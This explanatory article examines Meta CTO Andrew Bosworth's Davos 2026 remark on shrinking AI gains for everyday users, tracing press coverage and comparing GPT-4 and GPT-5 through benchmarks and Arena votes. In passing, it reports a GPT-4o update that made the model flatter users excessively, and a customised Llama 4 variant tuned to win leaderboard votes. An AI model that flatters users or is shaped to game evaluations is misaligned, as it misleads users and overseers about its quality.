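# Andrew Bosworth's January 2026 remark that everyday users may see smaller gains from new AI models

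## Who is Andrew Bosworth, and where did Meta stand in AI in January 2026?

Andrew Bosworth is the chief technology officer of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 21 January 2026, at a press briefing alongside the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he said that recent AI models could already answer the kinds of questions families ask every day, though further development could still improve answers to more complex queries. The news agency Reuters reported this in Dastin's *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*. The technology news site The Decoder went further in *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months*. Its headline ended by attributing to him the view that "big leaps for everyday users may be over".

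Bosworth's remark is part of a wider debate in 2025 and 2026 about how much ordinary people still gain when a company releases a better model. In this debate, an everyday question is the kind of request most people make to a chatbot, such as asking for a fact, a recipe, a short text or help with homework.

### Bosworth's role at Meta

Bosworth, known to most of the industry as Boz, joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. According to Meta's biography of him, *Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, he built the original News Feed, Messenger and Groups. He later ran the advertising product group, where annual revenue grew from $4 billion to $40 billion in five years. In 2017 he founded Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, and has headed it since. He became Meta's chief technology officer in 2022, according to MatthewBall.co's *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth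 on the Metaverse*.

His own field is therefore consumer devices. In *Charting the Next Frontier With AI*, a company post looking back on 2025, Bosworth wrote that Meta had sold millions of its AI glasses, and he described a new wearable band that turns nerve signals into commands for them. Virtual-reality headsets had done worse. Reality Labs laid off 10% of its staff in January 2026, and Bosworth told the technology reporter Alex Heath that virtual reality was "growing less quickly than we hoped" (*Why Meta did its big metaverse layoffs*, 2026).

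Bosworth is Meta's chief technology officer, but Alexandr Wang runs the laboratory that trains its models. Wang is chief AI officer, a post that Meta created for him in June 2025, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. Bosworth's biography also lists a new unit under him, the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which is meant to bring AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools) into Meta's own work and speed up improvements to its core models.

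### How companies make and compare models

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large network of simple processing units with adjustable connections. Developers train the model on examples instead of writing its knowledge in by hand, and the training procedure changes the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, plainly describes the stages of this process.

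Pre-training, the first large training run, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and becomes a "base model" with broad information but little polish. Post-training then refines the base model for its intended uses. Developers aim to make it useful, reliable and safe, though finished models still make up information at times. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers may train the base model further on chosen examples from one field, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer; for mathematics and computer code, it can depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between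 post-training and testing until the results satisfy them.

The public uses the model as part of a product, which also includes a chat window, web access, filters against harmful content and often other models of different sizes. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. A ChatGPT user may notice an improvement that comes from a better search tool rather than a new model. They may also miss the improvements in a newly announced model if ChatGPT sends their request to a smaller one.

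Until about 2024, most progress came from making models larger and pre-training them on more data. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. In a reasoning mode, the model uses that extra computing power to work through a problem at length, in written intermediate steps, before it answers. The gains from this have been largest in mathematics, coding and science.

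A *model generation* is a major numbered release in a company's line of models. The two generations that matter most for Bosworth's remark are GPT-4 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date on its own announcement, *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025). In the 29 months between them, OpenAI released several other models, including GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. A person who used ChatGPT throughout would therefore have seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

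A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model loses that status as rivals release better ones, so a company can improve its models every year and still fall behind. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and by late 2025 leading models answered over 90% of them correctly. Another, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions, on which they scored over 80%. Models often do better on benchmarks than in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". This happens because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks and because their questions sometimes turn up in the training data.

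### The disappointment of Llama 4

Meta released the fourth generation of its Llama models on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented two models, the smaller Scout and the larger Maverick, and described Maverick as better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. A third, much larger model, Behemoth, was still in training. On the same day, Meta began using the new models in its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

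Independent testers were less impressed, though their results were mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on its combined index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 53. The Llama models did really badly on long documents. Scout's selling point was that it could take in 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at once. But on Fiction.live's test, which asks questions about complicated stories, Scout answered only 15.6% correctly at 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Maverick answered 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures come from The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

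A dispute over a leaderboard did more damage to Meta's reputation. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Maverick had reached second place there with an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model the public could download. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to please human voters. The customised version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd, though The Decoder pointed out that the differences in score between models on the list were often marginal. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on the test questions, and blamed their uneven quality on early problems in the services that ran them.

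Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder summarised in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and thinks language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with the Llama models after the first. Still, his account of the leaderboard matches what LMArena had already made public.

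In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth substantially and that Meta had delayed its release from June to "fall or later", according to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

In January 2026 Bosworth told Heath that Llama 4 was a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything". Gairola's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'* (2026) quotes the remarks from Heath's post. Half a year later Bosworth explained the cause more fully in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published as *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026). He said that a laboratory needs some people to improve the current model and others to explore entirely new approaches for later ones. Meta, he said, had put everything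 it had into Llama 3, including the ideas it should have been developing for the future, and so "unwittingly killed the pipeline". By the time of Llama 4, the company was behind on reasoning and on "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing power by using only part of the network for each piece of text.

Meta's own announcement supports his second point, since it describes the Llama 4 models as the company's first with that design. But this is an executive's explanation after the fact. It concerns how research was planned and does not explain the customised model on the leaderboard.

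### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, responded by rebuilding the company's AI organisation. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Zuckerberg went from treating AI as one of several bets to treating it as the foundation of the whole business. News of a planned laboratory under Wang emerged in early June 2025. Goldman, in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (2025), described the laboratory as a bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

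On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in an internal memo. The new organisation combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means intelligence far beyond the human level in almost every field. Zuckerberg's stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

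Wang, who was to lead the new group, had founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with that company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined to head AI products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, when some of its offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million. Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025) reports these details and notes that Wang is not a computer scientist, which might not please the scientists already at Meta. In August Wang reorganised the group again.

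In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal gave the first account of what the laboratory was building, based on an internal question-and-answer session with Wang. Meta was working on a text model codenamed Avocado, with a particular emphasis on programming, and an image and video model codenamed Mango. The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026* put the planned release in the first half of 2026. Dastin, drawing on press reports from the same month, put Avocado's release in the first quarter.

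Meta had no new frontier model on the market when Bosworth spoke in Davos. He said that the laboratory had delivered its first important models internally that month and that much post-training remained. He did not say whether the models were Avocado, Mango or something else. Heath's *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model* refers to a single model, the first under Wang's leadership, and quotes Bosworth calling the early feedback "tremendous". That feedback came from within Meta, and outsiders could not check it. The models Meta released later in 2026 carried the Muse name.

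### Meta's commercial interest

Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in more than $40 billion a quarter in mid-2025, so it can fund AI research for a long time before the research pays for itself. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said investors wanted AI to bring the better products Meta had always promised, which would hold people's attention for longer and so sell more advertisements. In their view, a superintelligent model would only be a means to that end.

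The company was well placed to deliver such products because it could offer an assistant to users of WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram without persuading them to install a new app. Its models were its weak point. By July 2026 Bosworth was saying openly that Meta's developers also worked with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. He told Kantrowitz that a company needs a state-of-the-art model, a product, distribution and a good consumer experience, and that most of Meta's competitors had only one of the four. That description fits Google poorly, since it has its own models and also runs Search and Android. Bosworth saw tools for work as the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said Meta's focus was "100% on how this helps consumers in their lives".

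Bosworth had an interest in the claim he made at Davos. If a good model is already enough for everyday questions, a company that trails in models but reaches consumers easily has less to worry about. His division, Reality Labs, also sells the Ray-Ban Display glasses, which have Meta's AI built in. Earlier that January, Meta had paused their international launch to fill American orders first.

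## What did Bosworth say at Davos, and how was it reported?

Bosworth spoke to journalists in Davos on at least three occasions, once on Tuesday 20 January 2026 and twice the next day. Press accounts of two of these occasions include his point about everyday questions, almost entirely in paraphrase. Reuters quoted only his short description of the questions. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 comes from one paragraph in The Decoder that contains no direct quotation.

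### The Axios interview

The first occasion was an on-stage interview with Ina Fried, chief technology correspondent of the news site Axios, at its Davos venue, Axios House, on the Tuesday (Axios, 2026). Axios's own articles covered other parts of the conversation. *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* quoted Bosworth comparing AI investment to the building of the railways. Another article, which also covered interviews with executives from the drug company Takeda and the New York Times, focused on Meta's glasses and personal data.

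In that second article, Axios quoted Bosworth as saying that people come to the glasses "because they like the AI features" but stay because the product does other things well, such as taking photos, making calls and playing music. He also defended training AI on consumers' questions, arguing that a model that learns from these questions and their context will answer similar ones better in future. Refusing to allow this, he said, would risk "robbing future consumers of value". He expected consumers to decide for themselves how much data to trade for a better service.

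This argument bears on the remark about everyday questions because in it Bosworth predicted, in a direct quote, that answers to consumers' questions would improve. He did not say by how much, at least in the passages Axios printed, and Meta has an obvious interest in permission to train on what its users type. Still, the prediction is hard to reconcile with a belief that consumers have little more to gain.

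UploadVR's *Meta CTO Explains Layoffs & Strategy Shift* noted that Axios put the whole interview on YouTube. Axios's event page has videos but no transcripts. No transcript of Bosworth's interview has turned up elsewhere, nor has a written article quoting his exact words on GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The longest quotations from the video appeared on sites that follow virtual reality, whose readers wanted to know about the layoffs at Reality Labs. Road to VR's *Meta CTO* quoted Bosworth on Horizon Worlds, Meta's online social world. He said that having to build everything twice, for phones and for headsets, was "a tremendous tax on the team". He also said that making Horizon so prominent on Meta's Quest headsets had meant a "lack of focus" that made them worse to use. He added that Reality Labs was not shrinking overall, because Meta was moving the investment to wearable devices. TechRadar's *We're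 going to let VR be what it is* and Android Central's *We're going to let VR be what it is* covered the same part of the interview and left out his views on AI models' progress.

These sites also quote the same recording differently. Bosworth said Meta would let virtual reality "be what it is", and then, according to UploadVR, "what it does". TechRadar has "what it does great", and Android Central has "and what it does great". The difference doesn't matter here, but dropping a qualifier such as "mostly" or "so far" from a sentence about whether progress is slowing could change its meaning, and a paraphrase can lose such words even more easily.

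### The press briefing and the talk with Alex Heath

Dastin reported Bosworth's Wednesday press briefing for Reuters. Most of the direct quotations concern Meta's new laboratory. Bosworth said its staff were "basically six months into the work, not quite even", and their models were "very good". He called 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year", in which Meta had been building the laboratory and its infrastructure and buying electrical power. He also said there was "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before a company could deliver a model that its staff and consumers could use. Dastin noted that this last remark was about AI development in general.

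The passage about everyday questions comes third from the end of the article. Bosworth expected trends in consumer AI to firm up in 2026 and 2027. Dastin attributed this to recent advances, which had produced models able to answer the things people ask every day "with your family, your kids". Only the description of the questions is in Bosworth's words. Dastin worded the claim that models can already answer them and the qualification that further development could improve results for more complex queries.

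Bosworth concluded from this that the next two years were important for bringing consumer products to market. In the briefing, he presented the point as good news and as a reason to sell products now, since the models were ready for ordinary use.

His third appearance was a talk with Heath on the same Wednesday, before a live audience at Brunswick Home. There he made the remarks about Llama 4 and the slow growth of virtual reality. Bosworth also complained that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view", according to Heath's post in Gairola, and said that Meta's new model was "looking really good". Heath reported that Meta was still discussing whether and how to make this model open source, which would let outsiders use and adapt it.

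Heath introduced the full interview a week later with a list of its subjects, which included the increase in glasses production, humanoid robots, a new central organisation for computing power and the difficulty of putting advertisements into chatbots. The list did not include smaller gains for everyday users, and none of the quotations from the talk in the press coverage is about them.

### Two accounts of the same point

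The remark therefore exists in two versions, from two different occasions, and The Decoder's headline adds a third wording.

| Account | Occasion | Everyday questions | Harder or specialised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin | Press briefing, 21 January | Models can already answer "the kinds of things that you ask every day" (partly quotation) | Further development could improve results (paraphrase) |
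| The Decoder, article | Axios interview, 20 January | Improvements from one generation to the next, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5, are "getting smaller" (paraphrase) | Legal analysis, health diagnostics and personalisation still see significant gains (paraphrase) |
| The Decoder, headline | None given | "big leaps for everyday users may be over" (the outlet's wording) | None |

The first two versions are compatible but different claims. Dastin's is about how good the models are now, while The Decoder's is about how much they change between generations. A model could answer most everyday questions well and still improve noticeably, for instance by inventing fewer facts. The gains could also shrink while the answers were still poor. Someone could test the first claim by checking current answers to ordinary questions, and the second by comparing an older and a newer model's answers to the same questions.

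The Decoder's paraphrase and Bosworth's remarks to a room of reporters the next day both contrast ordinary requests with harder ones, where there is more left to gain. This similarity makes the paraphrase more credible. The Decoder's paragraph ends with his belief that the industry's huge investments will eventually pay off, which fits what Axios quoted from the same interview. So there is little reason to think that The Decoder misunderstood him badly.

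The example of GPT-4 and GPT-5 has no such support. It appears as an aside between dashes, and it is unclear whether Bosworth named the two models or the writer added them to explain what a model generation is. The example is the most specific part of the remark and the easiest to check, but if it turned out to be a bad one, the mistake might not be Bosworth's. Neither version includes a figure, benchmark or study that would show what he based the remark on.

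The two accounts also separate easy from hard in different ways. Dastin does it by the difficulty of the question, referring to "more complex queries", while The Decoder does it by type of use. Some of those uses are part of ordinary life, as when a parent asks a chatbot whether a child's rash needs a doctor, which is an everyday question about health. Personalisation, which means fitting answers to the individual, would also reach ordinary users directly. So by The Decoder's account, Bosworth expected at least one kind of continuing improvement that everyday users could notice.

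### From "getting smaller" to "may be over"

The headline loses this distinction because it refers to everyday *users*, while the article refers to everyday *queries*. The same person may ask for both a pancake recipe and help with a tenancy dispute. Bosworth's view, as the article reports it, implies that this person would see little change in the recipe and perhaps a good deal in the legal help. Someone who read only the headline would expect little change in either.

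The headline also shifts the claim from past models to future ones. "Getting smaller" describes a trend across models that companies had already released, and the one example is a step that OpenAI had completed five months earlier. "May be over" is a guess about future models that assumes the trend will continue. The article does not attribute such a forecast to Bosworth, but the headline does by using the words "CTO says".

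The Decoder's inference is understandable. If each step has been smaller than the last, many people would expect the next one to be small too, and the word "may" leaves room for doubt. The headline also says only that *big* leaps may be over, which is compatible with steady small improvements. The article is three short paragraphs long, so anyone who clicked on it would have reached the fuller version in under a minute. The risk was that people who saw only the headline, in a feed or a search result, would come away thinking that a senior Meta executive had announced the end of noticeable progress for the general public.

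The headline also joined two unrelated pieces of news. The article's first two paragraphs cover Meta's new models and attribute Bosworth's comments to a conversation with Reuters. The last paragraph, on everyday queries, draws on the Axios event of the day before. A reader of the headline could easily think that Meta's own new models had shown the leaps were over, but nothing in the article connects the two. At the time, Bosworth was publicly praising those models and wanted consumers to use them.

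### What readers of other outlets learned

Most people who read about Bosworth's visit would have missed the remark or met it as a detail near the end, partly because Dastin's Reuters story circulated in versions of different lengths. The shortest, which the Middle Eastern business site Zawya carried, covers only the "very good" models and their possible codenames. The version in Dubai's Khaleej Times adds the work still to do and the first returns on Meta's investments, but ends just before the passages on the "chaotic year" and everyday questions.

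Reuters seems to have published the story in stages. Both short versions contain the words "known as 'Boz'", which the full text lacks, and the one on Zawya credits two editors where the full text credits three. The Khaleej Times posted its short version at 11:08 p.m. Dubai time. The full text by Dastin in India's Sunday Guardian has a timestamp equivalent to 4:23 p.m. in Dubai. If both timestamps are right, the Khaleej Times published the short version almost seven hours after the full text was available. The short version reported that Meta's laboratory was making progress but omitted what that progress would mean for ordinary people.

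Outlets that had the full text usually put the laboratory first as well. PYMNTS headlined its story *Meta's AI Lab Delivers First Models In-House*. The Jerusalem Post printed both halves of the everyday passage but added a subheading about the "tremendously chaotic year". Readers who finished that story would have understood Bosworth much as Reuters did, as saying that models were good enough for family questions, that they could still improve on harder questions, and that the time had come to sell products. Techzine's *Meta CTO* also kept both halves, under a headline about the laboratory's "first high-quality models".

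The technology site eWEEK changed the story more than any of these. eWEEK's *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* (2026) turned Bosworth's "very good" into a breakthrough and a "dramatic turnaround" from Llama 4, and concluded that the delivery "validates the massive investment". Bosworth had given reporters no test results, and in Dastin's account he said the technology was not finished. eWEEK did mention the remaining work, but it put "tremendous work required" in quotation marks, and those words do not appear in the Reuters text.

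eWEEK used Bosworth's words about family and children to illustrate Meta's own "multimodal approach", meaning models that handle images as well as text, whereas Reuters had used them to explain why consumer AI in general was about to settle down. eWEEK also left out the point about complex queries. Its readers would have believed that Meta had made a technical leap and was aiming it at daily life. The Decoder's headline, based on Bosworth's remarks from the same week, suggested nearly the opposite.

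The Indian trade publication Storyboard18 (2026) stayed closer to its source. It accurately paraphrased the statement that recent systems could already handle the queries of users and families, but it too left out the half of the sentence about complex queries. It then described the next phase as turning these abilities into mass-market products. Without the omitted half, a reader could reasonably have concluded that, for consumers, work on the models was more or less done.

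## How big was the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 for ordinary questions?

GPT-5 was a large improvement on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but almost no improvement on the GPT-4o that many people were using in the summer of 2025. In blind votes, where people choose between two unlabelled answers, GPT-5 would beat the original GPT-4 about 70% of the time and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o slightly less than half the time.

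The Decoder gave the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as its example of improvements getting smaller, though the example may have been Bosworth's own. Critics and defenders of GPT-5 had already argued over the same comparison in August 2025.

### The launch in August 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models. A fast one answered most questions, a slower one used a reasoning mode for harder problems, and a program called a router chose which one handled each request. GPT-5 became the default for everyone and replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini all at once.

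*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI removed the older models without notice and that the router failed immediately. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that users could not tell which model had produced an answer. Someone who tried GPT-5 that week and found it unimpressive may have been judging only the fast model.

Many of the complaints were about tone. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer emojis. Earlier in 2025, the company had quickly withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. On test prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that such changes can leave users less satisfied. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring GPT-4o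 back, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. OpenAI then restored the earlier models for paying users.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the petition is evidence of how strongly some people felt, but not of how many felt that way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that business demand for the company's models had doubled after the release, but Lovely doubted that the increase would last.

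### The plateau articles and the replies

Several prominent articles presented GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was levelling off. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made the most developed case in the New Yorker and summarised it on his site. He argued that larger models and more pre-training had produced the big gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that AI companies then gained less from scaling up and turned to post-training from about autumn 2024. Newport compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his view, post-training could gradually improve products but could not deliver more big leaps.

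New Scientist's Alex Wilkins reached a similar conclusion from test scores. He wrote that on many benchmarks the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Lovely asked which benchmarks he meant, Wilkins said that models released years apart are hard to compare, but gave two examples. On MMLU, the test of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

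These examples are weak evidence of a slowdown. A score of 86% can rise by at most 14 points, so another 42-point gain was impossible. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third of the problems and GPT-5 failed about one in fifteen, a reduction of about four-fifths. But the scores fit a narrower claim, closer to Bosworth's, that GPT-5 had little room to improve on tasks GPT-4 already did well.

Lovely's main objection was that critics had compared GPT-4 with much older technology, but GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz conceded more to the critics in *GPT-5*, a post on his blog thezvi. He accepted that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, and that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he thought people were forgetting everything OpenAI had released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The name "GPT-5" was part of the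 problem because it led people to expect a leap as large as the one to GPT-4.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford took a third position in *GPT-5*, arguing that the model was only a small advance in intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people". About 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier, and they were getting a faster model that made fewer mistakes. They also no longer had to know the difference between "4o" and "o4". Wildeford's view is almost the opposite of the point The Decoder used GPT-5 to illustrate. However, some of the benefit depended on the router, which Wildeford called a great potential advance "if it works well", and the router did not work well at first.

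Newport's argument about training is harder to settle. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. According to the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and companies' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. So the turn to post-training did not slow progress, at least on benchmarks.

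But Newport complained that benchmark gains no longer translated into practical ones. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had not heard many companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. An index built from benchmarks cannot show whether Newport was right. Wildeford, who disagreed with Newport about the pace of progress, also warned that benchmarks favour the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, because both need answers that are easy to check.

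### A large gain in small steps

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing GPT-5 with different older models. On Epoch AI's index, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of about 24 points. But o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scores 146.8, so about 87% of that gain came before GPT-5. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch's range for GPT-4 is 114.6 to 132.7, but even at the top of that range, most of the gain came before August 2025.

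A paying subscriber who used o3 every day would have seen only the last three points, while someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2023 and came back for GPT-5 would have seen all 24. Several commentators thought OpenAI could have avoided the disappointment by naming its models differently. Wildeford would have given the name GPT-5 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Lovely thought the system OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 and later released as o3 would have seemed more worthy of the name.

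The comparison is less clear for someone on the free tier. The last GPT-4o on Epoch's list, from November 2024, scores 129.8, so the move to GPT-5 looks like a gain of 20 points. However, Epoch tested GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, while ChatGPT's router sent most questions to the fast model, which is not on Epoch's list. A question such as how long to boil an egg would have gone to the fast model.

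### Hard science, mathematics and software

The total gain on difficult tasks was very large. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of programming tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human programmer. Lovely gives METR's estimates as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

Epoch AI calculates that the length of task a model could complete grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took 34 months and the second took 29, so the length doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and about every six months in the second. By this measure progress did not slow, although Lovely took a similar difference between the two steps as a sign of a relative slowdown. Wildeford had predicted a figure of two hours and 54 minutes for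 GPT-5 from earlier trends, and the result fell well within his margin of error.

Direct comparisons on other tests are rare, because the tests that GPT-4 could do in 2023 had become too easy by 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real software faults, Lovely reports 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in how the testers set up the models. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists 30.8% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. That GPT-4o score is more than ten times the 2.8% reported for the earlier GPT-4, but GPT-4o was not ten times better at programming.

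OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5 with two models from April 2025: GPT-4.1, which answers directly, and o3, which reasons first. It does not compare GPT-5 with the original GPT-4.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
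| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 46.2% | 60.4% | 69.6% |
| COLLIE (writing to precise instructions) | 65.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1 and o3 came out two days apart, so the large differences between their columns come from the type of model rather than the passage of time. On most of these tests, reasoning made more difference than the step from o3 to GPT-5.

The last two tests are closer to ordinary use. MultiChallenge checks whether a model correctly uses what the user said earlier in a conversation, and COLLIE asks for text that meets a list of constraints. GPT-5 had almost no room to improve on COLLIE. On MultiChallenge, it did noticeably better than o3 but still failed about three times in ten, so a better model could still improve on plain conversation.

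The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a poor example of shrinking gains on hard tests. But those tests are a weak guide to everyday questions, partly because of how people choose benchmarks. Epoch looked for tests that GPT-4 had struggled with, which is sensible for measuring what the best models can do but leaves out everything GPT-4 already did well.

### Factual errors

The most relevant test for ordinary questions used anonymised prompts that OpenAI chose to resemble real ChatGPT traffic. With web search switched on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. In reasoning mode, GPT-5's answers were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. OpenAI ran the test itself and did not include the original GPT-4.

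The second comparison makes GPT-5's improvement look larger because o3 made things up unusually often. OpenAI's tables for developers give error rates on three sets of factual questions, without web search. On FActScore, 23.5% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 6.7% of GPT-4.1's and 2.8% of GPT-5's. On the other two sets, both from the LongFact benchmark, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both had error rates of around 1%. Someone switching from o3 to GPT-5 would have got much more accurate answers, but someone switching from GPT-4.1 might have gained very little.

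Even so, a 45% reduction compared with GPT-4o, the model petitioners wanted back, is a substantial improvement on everyday questions. The petitioners may not have noticed it, since people who don't already know the facts can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one.

### What blind votes measure

The blind votes come from LMArena, now called Arena, the site where Meta's customised Llama 4 model caused a dispute. Visitors can type any request and can declare a tie instead of choosing a winner. The site turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model on the Elo scale used in chess.

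Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Two models with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's expected win rate to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. The site calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other.

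Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automatic copy of the site's table from 11 February 2026, includes both the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ratings appear below, next to Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance.

| Model | Released | Epoch AI's index | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1287 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 128.3 | 1346 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 1402 |
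| GPT-4o, later version | March 2025 | not listed | 1442 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 1432 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 150.0 | 1434 |
| GPT-5, chat version | August 2025 | not listed | 1426 |

GPT-5's chat version is the best guide to everyday use because it is the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT. It leads the original GPT-4, which is almost two and a half years older, by 139 points, so voters would prefer its answer in about 69% of comparisons. The high-reasoning version would win about 70%.

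In the same table, the highest-rated GPT-3.5, from January 2024, has 1224 points, 63 fewer than GPT-4. On this measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than twice as large as the one before it. The comparison favors GPT-5, because OpenAI had more time to make that step and had improved GPT-3.5 after GPT-4's launch. Still, the votes are not evidence that GPT-5 was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 was over GPT-3.5.

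They do show that the improvement had already happened by the time GPT-5 came out. Between May 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o gained 96 points, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, through updates that didn't get a new version number. The chat version of GPT-5 then scored 16 points below the updated GPT-4o, which means it would win about 48% of comparisons between the two. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, from October 2025, had the updated GPT-4o, o3 and high-reasoning GPT-5 within three points of one another, a virtual tie. On the same page, GPT-5 ranked first for building websites, a more specialised task.

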